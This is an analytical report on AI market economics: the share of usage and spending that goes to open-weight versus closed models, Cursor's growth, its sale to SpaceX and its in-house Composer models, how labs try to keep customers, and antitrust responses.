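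This may help explain how open developers stay close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 on the index, almost as high as GPT-5's 150.0. But better training methods could also account for much of the saving in computing power, and no public data shows how much each contributed.

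Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that the closed labs' lead hadn't grown with their computing advantage, according to 4o4-ai. *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes his view that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, helps Chinese labs do well on benchmarks. He also finds closed models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, where distillation would presumably help least.

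A lab that relies on distillation depends on another lab to build a stronger model and sell access to it. Suppose a frontier lab finishes a model in March and sells access immediately, and a follower needs four months to learn from the model's answers. The follower catches up in July. If the frontier lab waits until June to sell access, the follower catches up in October, seven months after the frontier lab finished the model.

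Lambert expects frontier labs to delay access to their best models, partly for this reason. But delay would reduce their sales, possibly including sales to the followers, because some of what Anthropic earns from customers who break its terms may come from distillation.

### Many tokens, little money

Open-weight models now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. Their share was below 30 percent in 2025, but Tunguz put it at 69.1 percent by mid-2026.

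Most of the money still goes to closed models. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) finds that revenue on OpenRouter is concentrating sharply in closed models, even though open models lead by volume. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first by spending in April, at $25 million a month, but only about fourth by tokens, at 2.4 trillion. If both figures cover a month, customers paid about $10 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis paid only about $1 per million for a similar Claude model after discounts for reused text, so the spending estimate is probably too high.

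Better spending data comes from Vercel, which runs a similar routing service. The figures for open-weight models come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026):

| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

In Vercel's July data, a token from a closed model cost about six times as much on average as one from an open model. Closed models accounted for 91.4 percent of spending and 64 percent of tokens, and open models made up the rest. Anthropic alone accounted for 65 percent of spending and 30 percent of tokens. Vercel values every request at list price and counts only four open-weight developers, so the true shares will differ somewhat.

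The jump in spending on open models came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. So an open-weight developer can charge more for a better model, at least at first. Use of open models has also kept rising. On August 22, they accounted for a record 62 percent of Vercel's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

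Neither service is representative of all AI use. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. The data also leave out the labs' own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion tokens a day in October, while Google was already processing about 100 trillion a day across its products in May.

The usage missing from OpenRouter's data could change the result in either direction. Counting ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions would raise the closed models' share. But OpenRouter also leaves out fine-tuned models, which make up 95 percent of the volume at Fireworks, a company that hosts open models. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, so this omission is large. In a Menlo Ventures survey that Wing VC cites, open models' share of business use fell from 19 to 13 percent, but that was before the strong releases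 of mid-2026.

### Which companies have moved work to open models?

Several software companies now use open models for part of their work. Activant Capital, an investment firm, lists Cursor, Perplexity, Notion and Shopify among the companies that run fine-tuned models on Fireworks. Notion cut its response time from 2 seconds to 0.35 seconds. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions, makes billions of requests a week to its fine-tuned models, and its cost per million characters fell by 44 percent.

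Such results often come from the host that sells the service, so they are more likely to describe successes than failures. They also cover narrow, frequent tasks, where a company can collect examples and check the answers. A smaller specialized model has the best chance of replacing a general one on tasks like these.

Mozilla, which supports open-source software, names Microsoft and Uber as companies that are rethinking their use of paid, closed tools, but neither is a clear example of a move to open models. According to Activant Capital, Uber limited each engineer to $1,500 a month per coding tool, and Microsoft canceled most of its Claude Code licenses and moved employees to its own GitHub Copilot. Both companies were trying to spend less.

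About one in eight of Vercel's business customers used at least one open model in June, according to Constellation Research. Open models may soon handle more of those customers' work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth.

### Lambert's two-tier market

Lambert expects closed and open models to form two different markets (*Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Interconnects, 2026). He predicts that OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google will share the upper tier, much as three companies dominate cloud computing. He expects people who rely on coding agents to keep paying for the best one because a better agent visibly increases their output. He says he would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each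 to be worth $2–10 trillion in five to ten years.

In the lower tier, a business finds an open model good enough for a task and keeps it, since replacing it would take more work. One company trains the model, others host it and others adapt it. Each has competitors, so prices stay close to costs. Lambert thinks this tier will eventually be worth much more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although no single company in it will earn nearly as much.

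Vercel's July data fits his description of the upper tier. In coding, Anthropic took more than 80 percent of spending while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens.

The forecast for the lower tier is harder to support. Open models receive 8.6 percent of spending, so spending on them would have to grow more than tenfold relative to spending on closed models to match it. If the ratio of open to closed spending doubled every year, this would take about three and a half years. Lambert's measure is broader because it includes the companies that adapt and maintain open models, but nobody has published a total for that work.

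Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also make the boundary between the tiers less clear. If an open model is good enough for most professional coding, fewer customers will pay several times as much for the best closed one. But Vercel found that Kimi K3's early use was mostly new demand rather than work customers moved from older Kimi models.

### Who pays for open models?

A developer that releases its weights lets other companies compete for its customers. Suppose serving a model costs $1 per million tokens, and its developer charges $3 to recover the cost of training. Another company that hosts the same model paid nothing for training, so it can charge $1.50 and still make money.

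Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can support open models with profits from other businesses, but Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai can't. 4o4-ai reports that Lambert considers all three financially precarious if they keep releasing models as they do now. According to halfbuilt's summary of the same Lambert essay, developers release near-frontier open models at a loss and have less reason to continue as training costs rise.

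Meta's Llama models used to lead the open field, but the open models that attracted the most attention in the year to February 2026 all came from China (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). A likely reason is that Chinese labs earn far less from AI than American frontier labs do, so free copies threaten much less of their revenue. Open weights also help Chinese labs reach foreign companies that won't send data to China, because an American host can run the model.

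OpenAI has released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that was much weaker than its best one. It scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150.0. Thinking Machines, a newer American lab, released a larger open model called Inkling in July 2026. Lambert expects the United States to start regaining ground in the use of open models in early 2027, according to Interconnects.

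Chinese labs don't release the weights of all their models either. Epoch AI's database lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's paid service. Lambert expects more companies to release small models for particular tasks and fewer to release models close to the frontier.

If the main developers stopped releasing open models, existing copies would keep working. A company that uses Kimi K3 to translate documents might hardly notice. But if open models were six months behind the frontier when releases ended, and no other developer took over, they would be 18 months behind a year later. They would then do much less to limit what frontier labs can charge for demanding work.

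Lambert argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying AI on a large scale, so if one country banned strong open models, another would eventually release them.

### A shared model one step behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a group of middle powers, including European countries, pool their money and researchers to make sure that a good open model always exists. The model would stay one or two tiers behind the frontier. Members could use it if the frontier labs restricted access or if one company tried to lock in the market. The rest of the time, it would be ordinary shared infrastructure.

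Garicano and Saa-Requejo's plan would create another organisation that can train models and give its members a say in how it develops them. Downloading Kimi K3 provides neither the organisation nor a say in the model's development. An earlier blueprint for a "CERN for AI," named after the European physics laboratory, would stop releasing weights as its models became more capable, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo would keep weights open by default.

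They think the cost is manageable because the project wouldn't try to lead. Private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese labs stayed fairly close to American ones. These figures understate the cost of following because they leave out government support and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. The members would also have to keep paying for new versions, because old ones would soon fall too far behind.

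One reader objected that if competition makes frontier models unprofitable, Europe shouldn't spend public money to compete, and could instead support companies that build on cheap American models. The best answer is that the shared model is insurance against high AI prices. If it costs $5 billion a year and companies in the member countries spend $100 billion a year on AI, it pays for itself by keeping the prices they pay 5 percent lower than they would otherwise be. But while Chinese labs release strong models for free, a weaker public model would probably lower prices very little.

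Restricted access is a more convincing reason to buy that insurance. Vercel found that when Anthropic's Fable 5 returned after the June export-control order, its daily volume recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. The earlier users had evidently found alternatives, but a government worried about a longer or wider cutoff might still want a model that no other country can withdraw.

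A co-author of the CERN for AI blueprint doubts any strategy that relies on open models, and cites CAISI's results as evidence that Chinese ones are falling further behind. The later evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 make that trend less certain. The co-author also argues that Europe needs more computing power whatever it does about models. This argument is stronger, because in a cutoff the members would need enough chips to run the shared model for all their companies at once.

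## Can labs take over applications, and can application companies make their own models?

Both are happening, mostly in programming. Within a year of its launch, Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor, the coding tool that had been Anthropic's largest customer. Cursor responded by retraining a Chinese open-weight model that is much cheaper for it to run than Claude. Outside programming, labs have released many applications, but there is little evidence so far that they can win and keep specialists' customers.

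### How Cursor grew on its suppliers' models

Four friends from MIT founded Anysphere in 2022 and released Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, in March 2023. It ran mostly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's startup fund was an early investor. Its revenue grew extremely fast:

| Date | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $100 million |
| May 2025 | $500 million |
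| October–November 2025 | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion |
| May 2026 | $4 billion |
| August–September 2026 | about $4.6 billion |

The figures up to February come from Garfinkle's *Cursor’s crossroads* (2026) and the Forbes article *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (QOSHE, 2026). The April figure is from The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, and the May figure is an estimate by Sacra. The last figure is based on a SpaceX filing. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), Cursor brought in $608 million between August 14, when SpaceX bought it, and the end of September. At the rate of those 48 days, it would bring in about $4.6 billion in a full year, more than the eight application companies compared earlier take in together.

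Much of this money went to the companies that supplied the models. Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, reported that Cursor had negative gross margins, mainly because some individual subscribers used far more than they paid for. Business customers were more profitable because they paid partly by usage. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates the overall margin at about –20 percent, which means Cursor spent $120 for every $100 customers paid. Sacra's profile of the company says the margin was slightly above zero by April 2026. DVC's estimate of about 35 percent looks far too high for the whole company.

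Cursor's payments mattered to Anthropic too, but probably less than one widely repeated figure suggests. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍 cites an employee who said Cursor once supplied 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about ten times Cursor's, so to supply that share, Cursor would have had to spend $4 to $5 on Claude for every dollar it took in. The employee may have meant a narrower category of sales.

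### Claude Code and the sale to SpaceX

Anthropic told Cursor about Claude Code before releasing it in February 2025. According to 鲍, Anthropic's executives said it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. A year later, Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion, compared with Cursor's $2 billion.

Cursor was built to help programmers edit code, while Claude Code was built to take an instruction and do the work itself. Over the holidays at the end of 2025, Cursor's employees found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model good enough that they no longer had to check every line. On January 5, managers held a company meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model their top priority. In February, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage company, canceled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code.

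Cursor also had a cost problem that a better editor could not solve. Garfinkle writes that it effectively paid retail prices for models that Anthropic got wholesale. According to the Forbes article, people who had seen cost analyses said that a $200 monthly Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025 and about $5,000 by early 2026. Only the heaviest users reach these limits, and the figures may value tokens at list price, which is well above Anthropic's own cost.

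Suppose the average subscriber uses $500 of tokens a month at list price, and Anthropic's margin on them is 70 percent:

| Monthly result per subscriber | Anthropic | Competitor paying list price |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of model use | $150 | $500 |
| Gross profit | $50 | –$300 |

Anthropic can make money at a price that would ruin a competitor buying the same tokens. The competitor would need a 60 percent discount on those tokens to break even at that price.

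In April 2026 SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work instead (Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026)). SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June and completed the all-stock purchase on August 14 (Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor wanted SpaceX's chips to train larger models, and SpaceX wanted Cursor's programming data and customers. Musk said that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on a large amount of Cursor data.

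The sale created a new supply problem for Cursor. On August 28, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the lab would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide new ones in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), summarizing WIRED's reporting, put the contract's value at more than $1 billion a year. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. An OpenAI manager replied that token counts don't indicate revenue.

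OpenAI later extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on November 30. Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic and Google, but developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between labs, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). That neutrality is harder to believe in now that the product is named after its owner's model.

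### What one case can show

Cursor's history shows that an application company can grow very quickly while its supplier competes with it. Cursor doubled its revenue in the three months to February 2026, while Claude Code was overtaking it. Depending on a competing supplier hurt Cursor's profit more than its sales.

Cursor's owners still became rich. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $29.3 billion at the end, and SpaceX paid twice that. The price was about 15 times annual revenue for a business with almost no gross profit. Application companies can therefore gain market value long before they earn a profit, if a buyer has other reasons to want them.

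An application company that sells itself to one lab can also lose access to another lab's models. 鲍 recalls that Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale. Buyers who expect this will offer less for a company that relies on outside models, unless they have a good replacement.

But Cursor ran into trouble both because its supplier became a competitor and because programmers began to prefer agents to editors, and the two causes are hard to separate. An independent company with a better agent could have taken many of the same customers. Valon left because its staff no longer needed an editor, and it would have had the same reason to leave if an independent company had made Claude Code. Cognition, which is not owned by a lab and has built its business around an agent, has kept growing quickly.

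Programming is also unusually favorable to labs. They can test products on their own employees, who write code all day, and a computer can often check whether the code works. Even in programming, all six developers and founders Garfinkle interviewed described using several tools. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, expects the market to be "winner-take-some, or a winner-take-most."

### Labs' other applications

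OpenAI has long earned more from ChatGPT than from selling model access to developers. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from model access in early 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapur, but Claude Code was changing that. Both labs have since moved into other kinds of work:

| Field | Examples | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex | $2.5 billion (February 2026) and $1 billion (January 2026) |
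| Software security | Claude Security, in public beta | no figure |
| Office work | Claude Cowork, Claude Tag, ChatGPT's company knowledge feature | no separate figure |
| Finance | Claude for Financial Services | no separate figure |
| Law | Claude's tools for legal work | no separate figure |
| Consulting | Engineers who work inside customers' offices, Anthropic's partnership with PwC | no separate figure |

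The Codex figure comes from Asplund. Without comparable figures for the other fields, a lab's new product shows what the lab wants to sell but is little evidence of whether customers are buying it. Harvey doubled its revenue in about six months while Anthropic was entering legal work, so specialists can still grow there.

Consulting differs from the other fields because a lab can use it to sell its other products. An engineer who spends six months redesigning a bank's loan approvals around Claude earns the lab a fee and leaves behind a process that uses Claude every day. But consulting needs many more employees per dollar of revenue than selling tokens does, which is one reason labs work with consulting firms.

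Claude Tag, released in June 2026, goes furthest. Narayanan and Kapur describe it as perhaps the first product from a major lab to work like an employee rather than a tool. If companies bought AI as a substitute for staff, labs would compete for wage budgets, which are far larger than software budgets. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist this idea more than any other, because an agent that knows how every team works would be very hard to replace.

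### How a lab could keep its customers

Moving into applications helps a lab escape price competition only if customers find it costly to leave. Suppose a company plans two years ahead and switching suppliers would cost it $1.2 million. Its current supplier can charge up to $50,000 a month more than an equally good competitor ($1.2 million ÷ 24 months) before the company would save money by switching.

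Competitors know this when they first bid for the customer, so they may offer large discounts to earn the money back later. That could help explain why labs sell coding subscriptions so cheaply. For customers who sign up early, the discount offsets part of the higher price they pay later, but a new competitor has to fund the same discounts without an established business.

Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways labs could make it harder for customers to leave. The most promising is to store things the customer needs, such as documents, past conversations, instructions and custom workflows. PitchBook argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that they won't switch even if a competitor offers a better model. It puts Claude Code's share of business spending on coding tools at 54 percent.

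This protection may be weaker than it looks. Grok Build can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue old sessions from both Claude Code and Codex. Agents also make it cheaper to move data between systems, one of the jobs Valon gave Claude Code. Much of a company's most valuable information is held by Salesforce, Workday or SAP, which have little reason to let a lab take over their customers. A lab could instead control the agents that connect these systems, but open standards would let customers replace those agents.

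Software companies have also kept customers by attracting outside developers. People use Windows partly because so many programs run on it. OpenAI tried something similar with its GPT store, which failed, and Narayanan and Kapur consider Claude's plugins too limited to keep customers from leaving. Labs could get a stronger version of this effect by training on their customers' private work, since each customer would then improve the product for the next. Most businesses don't allow such training, but a lab might need only one willing customer in each industry to get started. Grok's reported gains from Cursor's data suggest that such data can be valuable.

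Contracts offer more immediate protection, though customers' commitments to Anthropic in September covered only about two months of sales. Large companies have experienced purchasing departments that can insist on the right to end a contract early, and competition authorities can easily examine the terms.

Bundling works better for Microsoft and Google than for OpenAI or Anthropic. When Microsoft adds Copilot to office software that a company already buys, the AI seems to cost nothing extra. If the bundle costs $40 and the same software without AI costs $35, an independent assistant has to compete with a price of $5. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite to put their assistants in, so bundling threatens them more than it helps them keep customers.

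Habit may keep customers even without a contract. People who rely on an assistant can lose the skill to do the work themselves, and they learn the quirks of one product. Some also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. This attachment was also a drawback for OpenAI, which had to keep running an old model. Programmers, who bring in much of the labs' revenue, seem far less attached to their tools, and many dropped Cursor within weeks.

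Habit could matter more in work whose quality is hard to judge. Clients can't easily tell whether a legal strategy was the best one available, even after the case ends, so they often choose lawyers by reputation. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that buyers may choose AI for such work the same way, and that price would then matter less.

Finally, labs could charge for results, as Sierra already does. This lets a seller that has already secured its customers collect more from them, though it doesn't make it harder for them to leave. If an agent saves a company $1 million and uses $20,000 of tokens, a 10 percent share of the savings brings in $100,000, five times as much as charging for the tokens. But payment by result can tempt both sides to cheat. If the fee is for each solved support request, customers can pay less by putting three problems into one request, and the seller can earn more by closing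 requests it hasn't solved. Labs are poorly equipped to settle the resulting disputes because they know much less about their customers' operations than established software companies do.

Rising bills give customers a reason to avoid all these arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In the same article, Matt Rogers, head of the appliance company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential." The labs' current revenue seems to depend more on having the best products than on locking customers in. But labs have had little time to build lock-in, and it would matter most if models stopped improving and customers had less reason to look for alternatives.

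### How Cursor built its own model

Cursor released its first coding model, Composer, in late 2025. It finished most tasks in under 30 seconds, and the company advertised it as four times as fast as similarly capable models (*Cursor introduces a new model built for agents*). About 20 researchers were working on Composer by March 2026.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made the second version. The researchers started with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a large amount of code. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the better attempts more likely. The model worked in a copy of the Cursor product with the same tools that customers use, so its training resembled the work it would later do.

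They also trained the model to save effort on easy requests, by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1–q) – 1] ÷ [k(1 – q)]

Here x measures effort, such as tokens written and tools used, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 points to the penalty, but going from 12 to 15 adds only about 0.8. The model therefore learns to answer simple questions quickly without giving up early on hard ones. A general-purpose lab could do this too, but Cursor knows which delays annoy programmers, and it saves money on every token the model doesn't write.

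Cursor's model Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, and 61.3 percent on Cursor's own test. Cursor's test is more realistic than public tests because it uses real requests from Cursor's engineers, with shorter instructions and much larger changes. But Cursor's model has an advantage on it because the model trained in the same software that runs the test. Garfinkle reports that Composer beat Claude Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks and that Composer 2 came in behind GPT-5.4.

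Cursor didn't necessarily pass the savings on to customers. Composer 1.5 cost Cursor much less to run than Anthropic's large models, but Cursor charged $3.50 per million input tokens for it, twice what it charged for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Composer 1.5 was still the second most popular model on the platform. This helps explain how Cursor's gross margin could rise from well below zero to slightly above it.

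Cursor says it did more than 85 percent of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. That figure probably describes training effort, and it doesn't mean that 85 percent of the model's ability came from Cursor. The company still needed Moonshot's weights as a starting point. ethanding argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that models built this way still trail the frontier on hard coding tasks, though the gap is narrowing.

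### When does an own model pay?

An application company gains if the savings on model use exceed the cost of building and updating the model. Suppose it can move 40 percent of its work to its own model, which costs a fifth as much per task as a lab's. It saves 32 percent of its bill (40% × 80%). If research and training cost $150 million a year, its bill must be at least:

$150 million ÷ 0.32 ≈ $470 million

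Of the eight application companies compared earlier, probably only Cognition has enough revenue to run up a bill that large. Many more could afford to fine-tune an open model for a few tasks. If fine-tuning costs $5 million a year and the model handles 10 percent of the work at the same saving, it pays for itself once the bill reaches about $63 million. This is consistent with how OpenEvidence and Bridgewater succeeded with models fine-tuned for narrow tasks.

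The calculation also depends on how quickly the company learns which answers were good. A company that makes a coding tool sees whether the programmer keeps a change and whether the program still runs. A company that writes business strategies may wait years to learn whether its advice was right, or never find out.

An application company can benefit from having its own model even if customers seldom choose it, because the model limits what a lab can charge the company. But this works only while the model stays close to the frontier, which requires constant spending on new versions. Cursor sold itself partly to get the chips it needed for this. So far, application companies have mostly made their models by adapting ones built by other developers.

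### When a supplier gains by squeezing its customers

A lab that sells to an application company and also competes with it has two ways to earn money from the same user. Suppose an independent coding tool has 100 customers who pay $100 each. It pays the lab $60 per customer, and computing costs the lab $30, so the lab makes $3,000 in total. The lab's own tool also sells for $100, with $30 of computing and $20 of other costs, so it makes $50 per customer. If the lab cuts off the independent tool, the result depends on where that tool's customers go:

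| Customers who move to the lab's own tool | Lab's profit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,000 | –$1,000 |
| 60 | $3,000 | none |
| 80 | $4,000 | +$1,000 |

The lab gains only if more than 60 percent of them move to its own product. That is unlikely if the independent tool can switch to another lab's model. Competition between labs therefore protects application companies, and a single lab with a much better model would be far more dangerous to them.

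A chip shortage changes the result because the lab can't serve everyone, so each customer of the independent tool uses capacity that the lab could sell directly. The same $30 of computing earns the lab $30 through the tool and $50 through its own product, so the lab gains by cutting off the tool when enough direct customers are waiting. Some of the pressure on application companies in 2026 may therefore ease when more data centers open.

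Economists have studied the same choice in older industries. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) explains that a platform's owner usually benefits when other companies make good products for it, because those products make the platform more valuable. The paper also lists exceptions, such as when an outside product could become a substitute for the platform. Cursor fits that exception because it could send its users to any lab's models, and then to its own.

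Amazon's online store provides some evidence of what happens when a platform owner competes with the companies that sell on its platform. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, found that Amazon entered about 3 percent of the product markets they followed over ten months, and was more likely to enter the successful ones. Shoppers benefited from cheaper shipping, but the affected sellers became less likely to try to grow. If AI works the same way, users will gain from labs' cheap coding tools at first but lose out later because other companies will start fewer new products.

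Labs also have to consider how their other customers will react. If squeezing one company made a lab an extra $200 million but led others to move $1 billion of spending elsewhere, the lab would lose $500 million of gross profit at a 50 percent margin. Spellbook's move to OpenAI after Anthropic entered legal software shows that customers can leave.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. OpenAI's stated reason is also plausible, since its contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Anthropic has kept selling to Cursor, although it competes with Cursor more directly than OpenAI does. Lambert expects labs to let their sales of model access decline to protect their higher-margin products. If he is right, more application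 companies will lose access to a lab's models, as Cursor did.

### Are clouds the real source of lock-in?

Mihir Kshirsagar, whose work Narayanan and Kapur summarize, thinks lock-in comes mainly from alliances between cloud providers and labs, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Like Narayanan and Kapur, he argues that the huge spending on data centers makes sense only if the companies expect to lock customers in.

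An alliance with a cloud company can help a lab win customers even if its model has no special features. A bank that keeps its records with Amazon has already approved Amazon's security and may have promised to spend a minimum amount there, so buying Claude through Amazon is easier than opening an account with a new supplier. Leaving a cloud company is also hard. In a 2025 decision on cloud services, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year.

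But the alliances are becoming less exclusive. *The Nuances of Cursor’s Gross Margin; Comparing GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft has lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. All three hyperscalers sell Claude. The financial ties have grown, though, and Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic (*OpenAI and Microsoft sever their exclusive relationship*).

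These changes suggest that the alliances help cloud companies keep customers more than they help labs. Amazon's customers can replace Claude with another model without moving their data, and Amazon still gets paid. Kshirsagar's argument therefore explains more convincingly how hyperscalers will keep their share than how OpenAI or Anthropic will.

### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares of the labs' revenue or ownership, and some had rights to be consulted or to limit what the labs did. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, raise the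 cost of switching cloud providers, and give cloud companies confidential information about the labs. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the largest technology companies by April 2024. It then examined five of them and blocked none:

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft's stake gave it too little influence |
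| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but little harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had not gained control |

In four of the five cases, the CMA decided that it had no power to investigate further, so those decisions are little evidence of whether the partnerships harm competition. The Inflection decision matters more widely because the CMA treated hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology as a merger. Google did something similar in July 2025, when it hired Windsurf's leaders. Cognition then bought the rest of the company.

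Merger rules can also miss small purchases. An FTC study published in 2021 found that five large technology companies made 616 acquisitions worth at least $1 million between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them in advance. Those figures predate generative AI, but a lab could similarly buy many young application companies before any single purchase attracted attention. Cursor's sale was far too large to go unnoticed. It also gave Claude Code and Codex a better-funded competitor, so blocking it would not obviously have helped customers.

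European authorities have looked more closely at access to customers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's plan to keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off its WhatsApp business service. Meta has its own assistant on WhatsApp, so the question, as with Cursor, is whether a company may refuse to supply a competitor that depends on it.

European and US law differ on the price problem that Cursor faced. A "margin squeeze" occurs when a supplier charges competitors so much, and its own customers so little, that an equally efficient competitor can't make a profit. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2011, in a case about the telecom company TeliaSonera, that a dominant company can break the law this way. The US Supreme Court largely rejected such claims in 2009, in a case about the internet provider linkLine. Even in Europe, a coding company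 would first have to show that the lab was dominant, which is difficult while several labs offer comparable models.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition authorities have focused too much on chips, clouds and models, and should pay more attention to applications. They want rules that let customers take their data and workflows elsewhere, common standards that let products work together, and clear information about the cost of leaving. These measures would be easiest to introduce now, while most customers can still leave without much trouble. A lab would lose little today from a rule that made every agent's memory and instructions portable, but it would have much more reason to fight the rule once its customers had spent five years building their work around its agents.
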